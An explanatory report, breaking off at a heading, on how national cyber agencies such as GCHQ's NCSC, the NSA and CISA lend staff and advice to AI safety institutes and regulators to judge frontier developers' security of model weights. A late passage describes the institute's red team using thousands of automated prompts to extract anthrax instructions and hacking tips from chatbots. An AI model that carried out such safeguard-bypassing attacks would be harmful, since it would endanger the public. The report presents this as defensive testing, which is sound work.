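# How national cyber agencies lend expertise to AI regulators and AI safety institutes

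## What has to be judged, and who lends expertise to whom

National cyber agencies protect a country's computer networks from hackers. Since 2023 governments have also set up bodies that test or regulate frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Few people in these newer bodies have ever defended a network against a foreign intelligence service, but the cyber agencies employ people who have. The agencies therefore lend their expertise by temporarily posting staff to the AI bodies, advising them, running tests with them and sharing findings. In this report, the cyber agency is called the lending agency and the AI body the borrowing body.

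AI regulators and safety institutes need cyber expertise largely because they have to judge developers' security claims. When a developer says that nobody, not even a hostile state, could steal its newest model, an official has to decide whether to believe it. The developer's engineers know their systems far better than the official does, and they have a stake in the decision. The official can read policies, question the security staff and ask for logs, but none of that shows what an attacker is able to do.

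### What a thief would take, and who could take it

The asset at stake is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that stealing them avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, a thief needs only its basic design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds that someone who holds the weights may be able to remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender, because copying terabytes is easier to notice than copying a document.

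RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Eight looked out of reach for amateurs, criminal groups and insiders but feasible for states. A leading state may have a large stock of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor) and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. It can also pick up the faint signals that hardware gives off, or get its own candidate hired. Because it has already paid for most of its tools, one more operation is cheap, so an estimate that a break-in "would cost $500,000" is of little use in judging the threat from a state.

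At the top of the range, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The official can use a checklist audit to show that a developer falls short, but it is much harder to show this way that a developer has done enough. The attack routes are largely independent, so excellent software security does not stop a bribed employee, and one forgotten, badly guarded copy of the weights undoes the protection of all the others. Checklists are also based on known attacks. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a list based on the public record will leave out some of the methods that matter most.

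The main argument for borrowing from cyber agencies is that some of their staff see such operations at first hand. This argument has limits, since RAND names several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

### The RAND scale

RAND's report also supplied the scale that most people in the field now use. It has five security levels, each defined by the attacker that a system can withstand. Levels 1 and 2 cover amateurs and opportunistic professionals. The upper three are the ones in dispute:

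- Level 3 likely stops criminal hacking syndicates and malicious insiders.
- Level 4 likely stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking services, which the top states can mount more than 100 times a year.
- Level 5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

"Safe from a state-level attacker" can thus mean level 4 or level 5, which differ widely. RAND's sample design for level 4 has four independent layers of security, and its design for level 5 has eight. The level 5 design also keeps the model's weights on a network with no outside connection, except where the model is in production use. In 2024 RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community.

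The experts agreed about levels 1 and 2, but some thought the level 3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An official who asks two good specialists about the same developer may therefore get opposite answers. RAND warned that its lists of measures are neither "a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

Developers have since taken up RAND's vocabulary more readily than its measures. Google ties its security levels to RAND's goals but expressly leaves out RAND's concrete measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, called Google's phrase "generally aligned with RAND" vague, but the April 2026 version of Google's framework still uses it. For a model that could greatly assist cyber attacks, Google recommends "level 2+", a step it added between RAND's second and third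 levels, which stops short of keeping out a state. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model, but argues that automated defences and social adaptation make costlier protection unwarranted. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially sped up AI progress and level 4 for those that could replace any of Google's own AI research teams. Google notes that its actual security may exceed these minimums.

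Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a higher level of security, "roughly in line with RAND SL4", for the whole industry once models can, for example, fully automate the work of top research teams. Its promise is weaker, though, because Anthropic says it cannot commit to this level alone. An earlier version required the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now holds that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

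Other publications deal with the top of the scale. The think tank IFP published a proposal for a national sprint towards level 5, written by people who also worked on the RAND report. Thiergart and colleagues drafted a standard meant to make that level reachable by 2028 or 2029, with input from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its own employees well enough or needs the government's help. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the five levels, first used for model weights, to research know-how, which is harder to guard because people remember it and talk about it. They too expect that levels 4 and 5 might need support from the national security community.

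One commentator's estimate, in the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3 today. The essay also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, without needing any of a state's special tools.

### Security assessments and capability tests

A security assessment is a judgement of how well a developer protects its models and systems against theft or sabotage. A developer can test its protection by hiring an elite outside team, giving it money, design documents and source code, and telling it to extract the model weights. RAND's level 3 design includes a team of this kind, and level 4 adds deliberate attempts to extract the weights. If the team succeeds, an official knows that the weights can be stolen. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that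 they are safe, because a foreign intelligence service may have better tools.

A capability test measures what a model can do. Before Google first releases a new frontier model to outsiders, it runs what it calls early warning evaluations, which measure, among other things, how much the model would help someone carry out a cyber attack. Google tries to give the model suitable software tools and extra computing power during the test, to approximate the systems that others would build around it. The test doesn't measure how well Google guards the model's weights.

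The two are easy to confuse, partly because both need skilled hackers and both are called "cyber". They are also connected, because under Google's and Anthropic's policies, what a model can do determines how much protection it should have. A high score on a hacking test shows that the protection matters, but the official still has to find out whether it exists.

Most of the documented lending supports capability tests. For instance, *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the standards institute NIST announced a task force drawn from several agencies when the US government said in May 2026 that it would test new models before their release. News that a cyber agency "helped to test" a model usually refers to tests of the model's abilities, which don't show whether the developer could protect it from theft.

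### The lending agencies

Two of the agencies that lend expertise are part of their countries' intelligence communities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications. The NCSC advises government, companies and the public, and helps manage serious cyber attacks.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) likewise combines foreign eavesdropping with defence, in its case of military and classified networks. In 2023 it announced an AI Security Center after an NSA study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center* (2023). The centre's web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, carries its current name and describes a mission centred on national security systems and the companies that supply the military. The page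 also mentions working with industry and other parts of government to defend "the Nation's SI", which could include a commercial developer's weights.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian counterpart in the Department of Homeland Security. It protects the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Some of its expertise reaches AI developers through its publications. RAND's first four levels, for example, incorporate CISA's guidance on "zero trust" networks, which check users and devices continually instead of trusting whatever is already inside.

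France's ANSSI works under the prime minister's office, and Germany's BSI under the interior ministry. Both defend government networks, set technical requirements and certify products, and neither is an intelligence service. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the member states and prepares EU certification schemes. It has no intelligence service of its own, so its knowledge of state attackers depends heavily on what national agencies choose to share.

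### The borrowing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It studies frontier models and tests them by agreement with their developers. CAISSI does similar work in the United States as part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026. Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model or answer questions about its defences.

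The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. The AI Office can therefore examine the developer's claim about its weights as a matter of legal compliance, whereas the two institutes can examine it only if the developer cooperates.

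| | Lending agencies | Borrowing body | Can the borrowing body compel developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | NCSC (part of GCHQ) | UK AI Security Institute | No |
| US | NSA, CISA | CAISSI | No |
| EU | ENISA, ANSSI (France), BSI (Germany) | EU AI Office | Yes |

A shared row means only that the bodies work in the same jurisdiction. The amount of help they have given each other varies widely, and for some pairs there is almost no public record of any.

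### "Super intelligence" in American names

The NSA centre's new name follows from a presidential order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in executive branch language. President Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on September 29, 2026, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order defines the new term as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, so an "SI" office need not deal with machines more intelligent than people. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

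Statutes keep the old term. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an internal cable extended the change to official titles but exempted legal language and historical records. Older documents also keep their names, including the June 2, 2026 executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Giella still found both terms on federal websites in early December, so a search for an American office or programme may need both.

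## Forms of lending, from advice to handing over the decision

When a government says a cyber agency is "supporting" an AI body, it can mean anything from publishing a checklist to issuing a ruling that the AI body must accept. This support takes six forms, which differ mainly in who controls the expert and who is responsible for the conclusion.

### The six forms

When the lending agency publishes guidance, it describes good security practices for anyone to use. CISA's advice on zero trust networks, which RAND built into its security levels, is an example. The agency does not examine a particular developer, so the official has to work out how the general advice applies.

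In case-by-case advice, an expert answers a question about one developer. The expert stays at the lending agency, handles the question alongside other duties and sees only what the official passes on.

In a secondment, the expert works inside the borrowing body for a limited time and under its managers, while the lending agency remains the employer. Liaison officers also sit in another agency's building, but their own agency still directs their work. The US Department of Defense's staffing rules (2013) treat liaison officers as doing a defence job at another location.

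A standing task force brings together members from several agencies and continues from one case to the next. Members stay employed by their home agencies and usually report to the same managers as before. Because they have already agreed on procedures and sorted out security clearances, they can start quickly when a new model arrives. Outsiders may struggle to tell which agency is responsible for the group's conclusions.

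In joint testing, staff from both bodies follow a shared plan, whereas in commissioned testing the borrowing body orders a test and the lending agency runs it. Either kind of test may measure what a model can do or how well its developer protects it.

In the last form, a law or the government gives the decision to the cyber agency, and the AI body receives only the result. The US executive order of June 2, 2026 did this for one question by letting the NSA's director designate which models have advanced hacking ability.

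The table gives the usual arrangement for each form, though individual agreements may differ.

| Form | Who employs the expert? | Who directs the work? | Who sees the developer's evidence? | Who signs the finding? | What stays with the borrowing body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published guidance | Lending agency | Lending agency | Borrowing body | Borrowing body | A public document |
| Case-by-case advice | Lending agency | Lending agency, within the question asked | Borrowing body; the expert sees what it passes on | Borrowing body | An opinion, perhaps without full reasons |
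| Secondment | Lending agency | Borrowing body | Borrowing body, including the expert | Borrowing body | A reasoned assessment and what colleagues learned |
| Standing task force | Each member's own agency | The chair, or the members jointly | Members, as far as the group's rules allow | The chair, the group or each agency for itself | Contacts, procedures and shared findings |
| Joint or commissioned testing | Each body employs its own testers | Both bodies, or the lending agency to the borrower's order | The testers, and the borrowing body as agreed | The testers sign the test report; the borrowing body signs its own conclusion | A test report, perhaps with logs and tools |
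| Transfer of the decision | Lending agency | Lending agency | Lending agency | Lending agency | The result |

The boundaries between these forms are less firm in practice. An official who cannot question an expert's opinion will tend to sign it, so advice can end up handing the decision to the expert without anyone intending it.

### Secondment and permanent moves

When an expert moves permanently, the AI body keeps the person's skills, but the cyber agency loses them and no longer has a reason to keep its former employee up to date. A seconded expert returns to the cyber agency with recent AI experience and can resume current work on foreign hackers, but the AI body has to find a successor.

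British civil servants who change departments permanently normally take their personnel record, pension details and any valid security clearance with them, according to the government's *Guidance for civil servants* (2024). A lender can also lose an employee through a temporary move, because under the British *Loans policy*, updated in November 2025, a loan ends when the employee accepts a permanent job with the host. The US Department of Defense guards against one form of this loss by refusing to post people elsewhere for their last tour before they retire or leave.

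### United States: the borrower normally pays

The US legal term for a secondment is a "detail". GAO's *Questions Concerning the Detailing of HHS Employees* (1985), a decision by Congress's audit office, defines a detail as a temporary move to a different position, after which the employee returns to regular duties. A union had complained that the health department lent 78 employees from one office, 15 of them to other agencies, and kept paying them. The postings cost $1.776 million.

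GAO let those postings stand but changed the rule for later ones. It had long allowed the lender to pay because it saw all agencies as branches of one government. It now reasoned that Congress funds each agency for its own purposes, so an agency that pays its staff to do another agency's work misspends its own budget and adds to the other's. The borrower must pay, with two main exceptions. The lender may pay if the work is related to its own and helps it achieve a purpose that Congress funded, or if the effect on its budget is negligible.

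Payment usually rests on the Economy Act of 1932, now part of the U.S. Code's *Money and Finance* title. The act lets one agency order services from another on four conditions:

- The ordering agency has the money.
- Its head judges the order to be in the government's best interest.
- The other agency can provide the service or obtain it by contract.
- No company could provide it as conveniently or cheaply.

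The borrowing agency pays the actual cost. The act covers services, so it can be used for commissioned testing as well as secondments. The fourth condition matters because private firms also test developers' systems by attacking them for a fee. If NIST wanted to pay for NSA staff under the act, its officials would have to decide that a commercial team would not do as well.

FAR's *The Economy Act*, a section of the federal procurement rules, states that the act applies only when no more specific law does. The *Reimbursable detail model agreement* from the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, reflects this by requiring a signed justification if the parties rely on the Economy Act but letting them cite a more specific law instead.

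GAO held that an agency can lend staff free of charge only if the posting helps it do its own job, and that a shared interest is not enough. The NSA's mission of defending American AI might therefore not be enough to justify lending someone to NIST's AI institute for free. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, generally forgoes payment only if it also benefits more than the borrower. Its rules cover "Defense Agencies" without naming the NSA and exempt exchanges under the intelligence community's joint duty programme, so some NSA postings may follow other terms. Cyber staff may also be exempt. Nextgov's *OPM Offers New Guidance for Cybersecurity Rotational Programs* (2020) reports a memo from OPM, the federal personnel office, that lets an agency treat a rotation as training and keep paying the salary.

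The procedure is simpler within a single department. The U.S. Code's *Details; within Executive or military departments* lets the department's head move staff between its offices by written order for up to 120 days at a time, and renew the order. NIST cannot use this rule to borrow staff from the cyber agencies, because NIST, CISA and the NSA belong to three different departments. Defense staff can be posted outside their department for up to four consecutive years, but they may not go straight from one such posting to another.

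The two agencies decide between themselves whose instructions the expert follows, since neither the Economy Act nor GAO's decision settles this. For unpaid postings, *Detail of Employees*, an order from GSA (the agency that manages federal property and purchasing), requires a memorandum covering supervision, duration and costs. An outsider would therefore need to see the agreement to learn who directed a particular expert.

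### United Kingdom: loans and secondments

In *Civil Service secondments and loans*, the British government calls a civil servant's temporary move to another department a loan and a temporary move to an outside organisation a secondment. The AI Security Institute is part of a department, so a civil servant who joins it temporarily from another department is on loan.

The *Loans policy* limits loans to two years unless there is an exceptional business reason. On loans shorter than six months, the employee stays on the home department's payroll and under its terms and appraisal system. The home department normally cannot bill the host for these loans, partly because the invoice would be subject to 20% value-added tax. On longer loans, the host pays the salary and applies its own terms and appraisal system.

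For short postings, this is nearly the reverse of the American rule. A three-month loan costs the host almost nothing, while the lender pays a specialist it cannot use. Either side can also end a loan early for urgent business need, which a cyber agency would have during a major attack. The policy is written for government departments and does not mention the intelligence agencies, so GCHQ may lend people on different terms.

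A secondment in the British sense could bring in a specialist from a security company or a university. Civil Service Careers' *Civil Service Secondments* explains that the outside employer usually keeps the person on its payroll and the host department reimburses the employer. The secondment is again limited to two years unless there is a specific justification for a longer one. The secondee goes through the same pre-appointment checks as any new recruit, and the two organisations look for conflicts of interest.

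Civil servants seconded to an outside body remain civil servants and must still follow the conduct and disclosure rules in the Civil Service management code (2016). A minister confirmed the principle in the House of Lords in March 2026 (Hansard, *UK Public Servants*, 2026).

### European Commission: seconded national experts

The EU AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission's own secondment rules apply to it. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008) sets out these rules. The Commission has since amended them, but the University of Zagreb's *SNE recruitment* (2026), a notice to Croatian applicants, still cites that decision as the governing text.

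A person posted to the Commission under this scheme is called a "seconded national expert". The home employer keeps paying the salary and remains responsible for social security and pension. The Commission normally adds a living allowance, though the two sides can agree on a posting without one. The first posting lasts between six months and two years, and extensions can bring the total to four years, or exceptionally six. The scheme is meant mainly for staff of national, regional and local administrations, so it suits ANSSI and BSI. ENISA is an EU body, so it falls outside the scheme's normal scope.

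The duty of loyalty is more explicit in the EU rules than in the American and British ones. The expert must act solely in the EU's interest and may not take instructions from any government, including the one paying their salary. A duty of loyalty continues after the posting ends. The EU also owns whatever the expert produces in the job.

To check for conflicts of interest, the Commission department describes the planned duties to the expert and the home employer before the posting starts. Both must confirm in writing that they know of no reason against the assignment, and must report any later change. This check depends heavily on what the employer and the expert choose to disclose. The expert must not handle matters that affect their family or financial interests. If the department considers the work sensitive, the expert needs a security clearance before recruitment.

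A seconded expert assists and advises, but cannot hold a middle or senior management post or make commitments on the Commission's behalf. Only the Commission can approve the results of the expert's work and sign the official documents. So a French or German specialist could draft an entire assessment of a developer's defences, but a Commission official would still have to answer for it. The home employer can ask for the expert back with three months' notice, or without notice if its essential interests require it.

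### A worked case: 60 days to judge a claim

Suppose a regulator has 60 days to judge a developer's claim that its model weights are safe from state-level attackers. The regulator can demand documents, and it has the developer's security policies and network diagrams, along with a report from a private team that tried and failed to steal the weights. Its engineers are good, but none has worked against a foreign intelligence service. The regulator asks which attackers the claim covers, and the developer says it meets RAND's security level 4, which should stop most standard operations by the leading states.

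Advice can begin on the first day if the regulator is allowed to share the documents. Some weeks later, the cyber agency might reply that the network design looks sound, that the checks on contractors look weak, and that the private team never examined the hardware. On day 60, the regulator has a list of doubts and better questions to ask. If the developer disputes the list, the regulator's own staff have to defend points they may only half understand.

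Whether a secondment helps depends first on when the expert arrives:

- In the United States, the Department of Defense wants a request at least 30 working days before the start. A request on the first day therefore leaves 18 days at most, unless officials grant a waiver. Other agencies may be no faster: GSA's *External details*, a staff handbook, gives an average processing time of two and a half to three months.
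- In the United Kingdom, an emergency loan can start before anyone has signed the agreement, provided the paperwork follows within two weeks. The expert could arrive in the first week. A permanent recruit might come too late, because the old department normally has up to eight weeks to release the person.
- At the European Commission, experts go through an open selection, start only on the 1st or 16th of a month and stay for at least six months. The regulator would in practice need to have the expert in place already.

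An expert who arrives in time can read the whole file, interview the developer's engineers and ask more precise questions when an answer is vague. On day 60 the regulator has a reasoned assessment that it can sign and explain, and its staff have watched the expert produce it. But the assessment is still largely one person's judgement, made without trying to take the model's weights, and hardly anyone is expert in all the attack routes on RAND's list.

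Joint testing would fill that last gap. The testers need access, agreed limits and probably the developer's cooperation. If the preparations take three weeks and the report takes one, about four weeks remain for the attack. If the testers reach the weights by a route that level 4 should block, the regulator has strong evidence against the claim, supported by logs.

The regulator would learn less from a failed attack. Ten testers working for four weeks put in 40 person-weeks, and they may hold back their best tools rather than reveal them to a company. If the developer had claimed level 5, the relevant attacker would be an operation of 1,000 specialists putting in roughly 50,000 person-weeks a year.

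Under a transfer, the regulator receives a decision on day 60. This may be the best-informed answer of all, because the cyber agency can use secret knowledge of what foreign services can do. But the regulator may get little more than a yes or a no, with reasons it cannot show to the developer or perhaps even read. Its staff will be little better prepared for the next case. A transfer also needs a legal basis, which a regulator is unlikely to obtain within 60 days.

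The regulator could also combine the forms. An expert already seconded to its office could spend the first week finding the attack routes that the private team had neglected, and the cyber agency could then test only those. The regulator would sign an assessment that draws on both the expert's work and the agency's tests. This would work only if the regulator had arranged the secondment before the developer made its claim.

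## Shared staff and advice between GCHQ and the UK AI Security Institute

GCHQ's link with the UK AI Security Institute began with the institute's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, joined the taskforce's external advisory board in 2023, according to GovConExec's *Academic, Industry Experts Join UK AI Taskforce Advisory Board*. Since then a senior GCHQ official has run the institute for most of a year, and specialists from the NCSC, GCHQ's cyber security arm, have worked with the institute's staff. Their published work covers what AI models can do and how to defend government systems. Neither body has published an assessment of whether a developer could protect its models from a hostile state.

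### The 2025 renaming

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The government promised in a press release that the institute would work with the national security community and build on the NCSC's expertise (*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Kyle repeated the promise ten days later in a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

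The promise could cover anything from reading the NCSC's guidance to hosting its staff. Neither document mentions secondments, a budget or a formal agreement with the NCSC. The plans for crime were more specific. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team to do research jointly with the Home Office. Kyle announced no equivalent team for cyber security.

Kyle justified the new name by saying it better described what the institute had always done. It studied how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks or commit crimes such as fraud. He told Parliament that bias and freedom of speech were outside its remit, and that his department dealt with bias through other programmes. He said the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed that the focus had been on security from the start, but also described the "deepening partnership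 with the national security community" as part of a next stage.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, took the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect of the AI Security Institute investigating the dangers of such use, for example that an adversary could extract sensitive data from a model's training set. But Khlaaf feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would lead to these systems being cleared before they were ready, and wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

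That complaint concerns the depth and independence of the institute's tests more than the range of its subjects. Hersey (2025) argues more directly that the institute's focus has narrowed in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, which interpreted a later appointment as a step towards security and defence and away from safety.

The institute's later work gives that charge only limited support. By June 2026 it had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, according to its job advertisement *Director AISI*. Its website also features a large study of how chatbots persuade people. In November 2026 the institute's directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. Burnham read the warning to MPs,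 according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Khlaaf's point about independence is harder to answer, because the institute needs the companies' consent to test their models.

### Adam Beaumont's year at the institute

Hersey had in mind the appointment of Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, who became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that the institute confirmed his role in October, after a journalist asked about it. Beaumont replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, whom the parent department had promoted. According to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he led an AI research lab and oversaw GCHQ's efforts to understand AI threats.

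The biography and press reports leave it unclear whether this was a temporary posting or a permanent move. The biography says he was "previously" at GCHQ, and Transformer called him GCHQ's former AI chief and said he had started a policy fellowship at Cambridge in August 2025. Those details suggest he had given up his old job. But when he left the institute in August 2026, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that he was returning to a previous position at GCHQ.

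His return to GCHQ makes a temporary posting more likely, though GCHQ could also have rehired him. His roughly eleven months would fit within the usual two-year limit on civil service loans.

Beaumont's posting also differs from a secondment that would help an official judge a developer's security. He ran the institute, so he could set its priorities, and he knew whom to call at GCHQ. Transformer expected him to strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. There is no public evidence that he examined any developer's defences himself.

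The institute's director is Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who advised the prime minister on AI in 2023 and 2024 and led the work to set up the institute. His official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, lists no post in an intelligence agency. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer when de Zoete became director. He previously led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams, according to his biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Both appear as directors on de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

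The June advertisement for the director's job shows that the institute did not intend its link with the agencies to depend on having a GCHQ official in charge. Under the advertised terms, the director is responsible for national security and for dealings with the national security community, while an equal co-leader, the chief research officer, directs the science. The requested stay of at least three years was not binding, but it is longer than an ordinary loan, so the institute was evidently looking for someone more permanent.

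The AI Security Institute's place in government has become less clear. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had housed the institute since its founding. UKTN described the department as scrapped, but the institute's website still placed the institute there in November 2026.

### How many staff come from GCHQ

No public figure shows how many of the institute's staff come from GCHQ, how many of those are on loan or how long they stay. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), The Star's reprint of a New York Times article, describes roughly 100 employees from "British intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies", without a breakdown. The director's advertisement, published a few weeks later, gives a total of about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. The newspaper may have counted only the technical staff.

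In October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed eight openings, including one for its cyber and autonomous systems team and one for its red team, which attacks AI models to find weaknesses. None of the job titles mentioned a secondment or the assessment of developers' security. This is weak evidence against staff sharing, since GCHQ could lend someone without a public advertisement.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

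The NCSC and the institute are also partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). Pat McFadden, a senior minister, announced it at a NATO cyber defence conference in London on November 25, 2024. The government provided an initial £8 million for research and encouraged companies to add their own money, according to *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024).

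Markson lists ten partners:

- The Foreign Office and DSIT.
- GCHQ, the NCSC and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.
- The AI institute, then still called the AI Safety Institute.
- The Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast.
- Plexal, an innovation consultancy.

LASR was also meant to work with allied countries, beginning with NATO members and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

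McFadden said LASR would assess how AI affects national security. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* describes a broader mission that includes reducing risks "to and from AI", building skills and turning research into commercial products. Risks to AI could include theft of model weights, so research on protecting weights would fit the mission. Neither account describes a project in which LASR examined a developer's security.

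The two accounts also leave unclear what the NCSC and the AI Security Institute each contribute. Markson names both as partners but does not specify which money or tasks come from each. The Turing Institute's shorter list mentions DSIT and "intelligence agencies" without naming either body. Kyle's 2025 statement treated LASR as a separate organisation that the AI Security Institute would work with. LASR therefore gives experts from both bodies a place to meet and do research, but it is not a task force that an official could ask to examine a particular developer.

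### What the NCSC and the institute have done together

Kate, whose surname the NCSC does not publish, is its technical director for the security of AI research. In a 2026 interview with Grant Powell for BCS, the British computing society, she said that government responsibility for AI safety testing lies largely with the institute. The NCSC works closely with it where their roles overlap, "particularly on cyber capable models and the robustness of guardrails". These topics cover what models can do and whether they refuse harmful requests. She did not mention developers' own networks or say how many NCSC staff take part.

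In spring 2026 the two bodies jointly wrote a public blog post on how defenders can use AI, introduced in the AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. The post advises organisations in general on strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. It does not examine the companies that build the models.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, held weekly hackathons over about a month to search government software for weaknesses using AI. Specialists from the NCSC and the institute took part. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the government's case study, describes how teams from nine government organisations searched publicly available government code. One team passed each set of code through six AI agents in turn. Each agent checked and challenged the previous one's work, and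 a person then verified the results.

The teams reported 407 findings, some of which other safeguards already covered, and spent £13,000 running the models. In one case, an outsider could make a government software project's automated systems run the outsider's code by posting a specially written comment on the project. The attacker might then have been able to steal passwords and tamper with the software. The government says it has fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

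This is the best-documented case of the two bodies testing real systems together. The case study does not record which specialists did what, but it shows the value of combining their knowledge. The institute had found that many models perform similarly at scanning code if people set up the task well, and the hackathon results supported this on real government software. Human experts still had to break the problem down and decide which findings mattered.

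The same method would be harder to use on an AI developer. The hackathon teams began with public code that had already been checked extensively, so they could share it with the model providers with little further review. The systems that guard a developer's weights are private, and the developer would have to give the testers access. The government plans to extend the hackathons to its own private code, where the NCSC and the institute should face conditions somewhat closer to a developer's.

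The two bodies have also responded to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, noted in August 2026 that the NCSC had issued advice on managing the risks after the institute published a report on one such incident. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute, the NCSC and the culture and digital department would develop ways to contain such incidents. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that many details were still unsettled.

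Cyber Shield, a larger NCSC initiative, appears to be connected to the institute only through DSIT. The NCSC and DSIT want to develop AI agents that find weaknesses in Britain's important networks and contain breaches. Conventus Law, a legal news service, reports that they invited universities, infrastructure operators, cyber security companies and frontier AI developers to take part, but does not name the institute. The NCSC said that Cyber Shield faced "significant delivery challenges" and could work only with the help of AI developers and infrastructure operators, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

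### Have they assessed a developer's defences?

The institute tests the safeguards that developers build to make models refuse dangerous requests. According to The Star, four of the institute's experts used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. The red team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute reports such weaknesses to the companies, which try to fix them and report back.

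The testers attack the model by sending it requests, as a user would. These tests are not security assessments either, because they don't check whether someone could steal the model.

The institute's published dealings with developers also focus on the models. A different team, the Sovereign AI unit, made the government's February 2025 agreement with Anthropic, which mainly concerned public services and scientific research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the time that the company would keep working with the institute to "research and evaluate AI capabilities". The institute's website describes a newer agreement with Google DeepMind as a research partnership. It also features a comparison of hacking ability, in which recent models with openly available weights performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

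Kate told Powell that the NCSC supported the government departments that shaped ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. An official assessing a developer could compare its security measures with this baseline, but meeting the baseline would not show that the developer could stop an attack by a leading state.

The institute or the NCSC may have assessed a developer privately. The Star reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. But it also reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained and created. If developers withhold that, they may be at least as reluctant to hand over the network diagrams, access logs and employee vetting details that a security assessment would need.

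### No power to compel, and a bill that may change this

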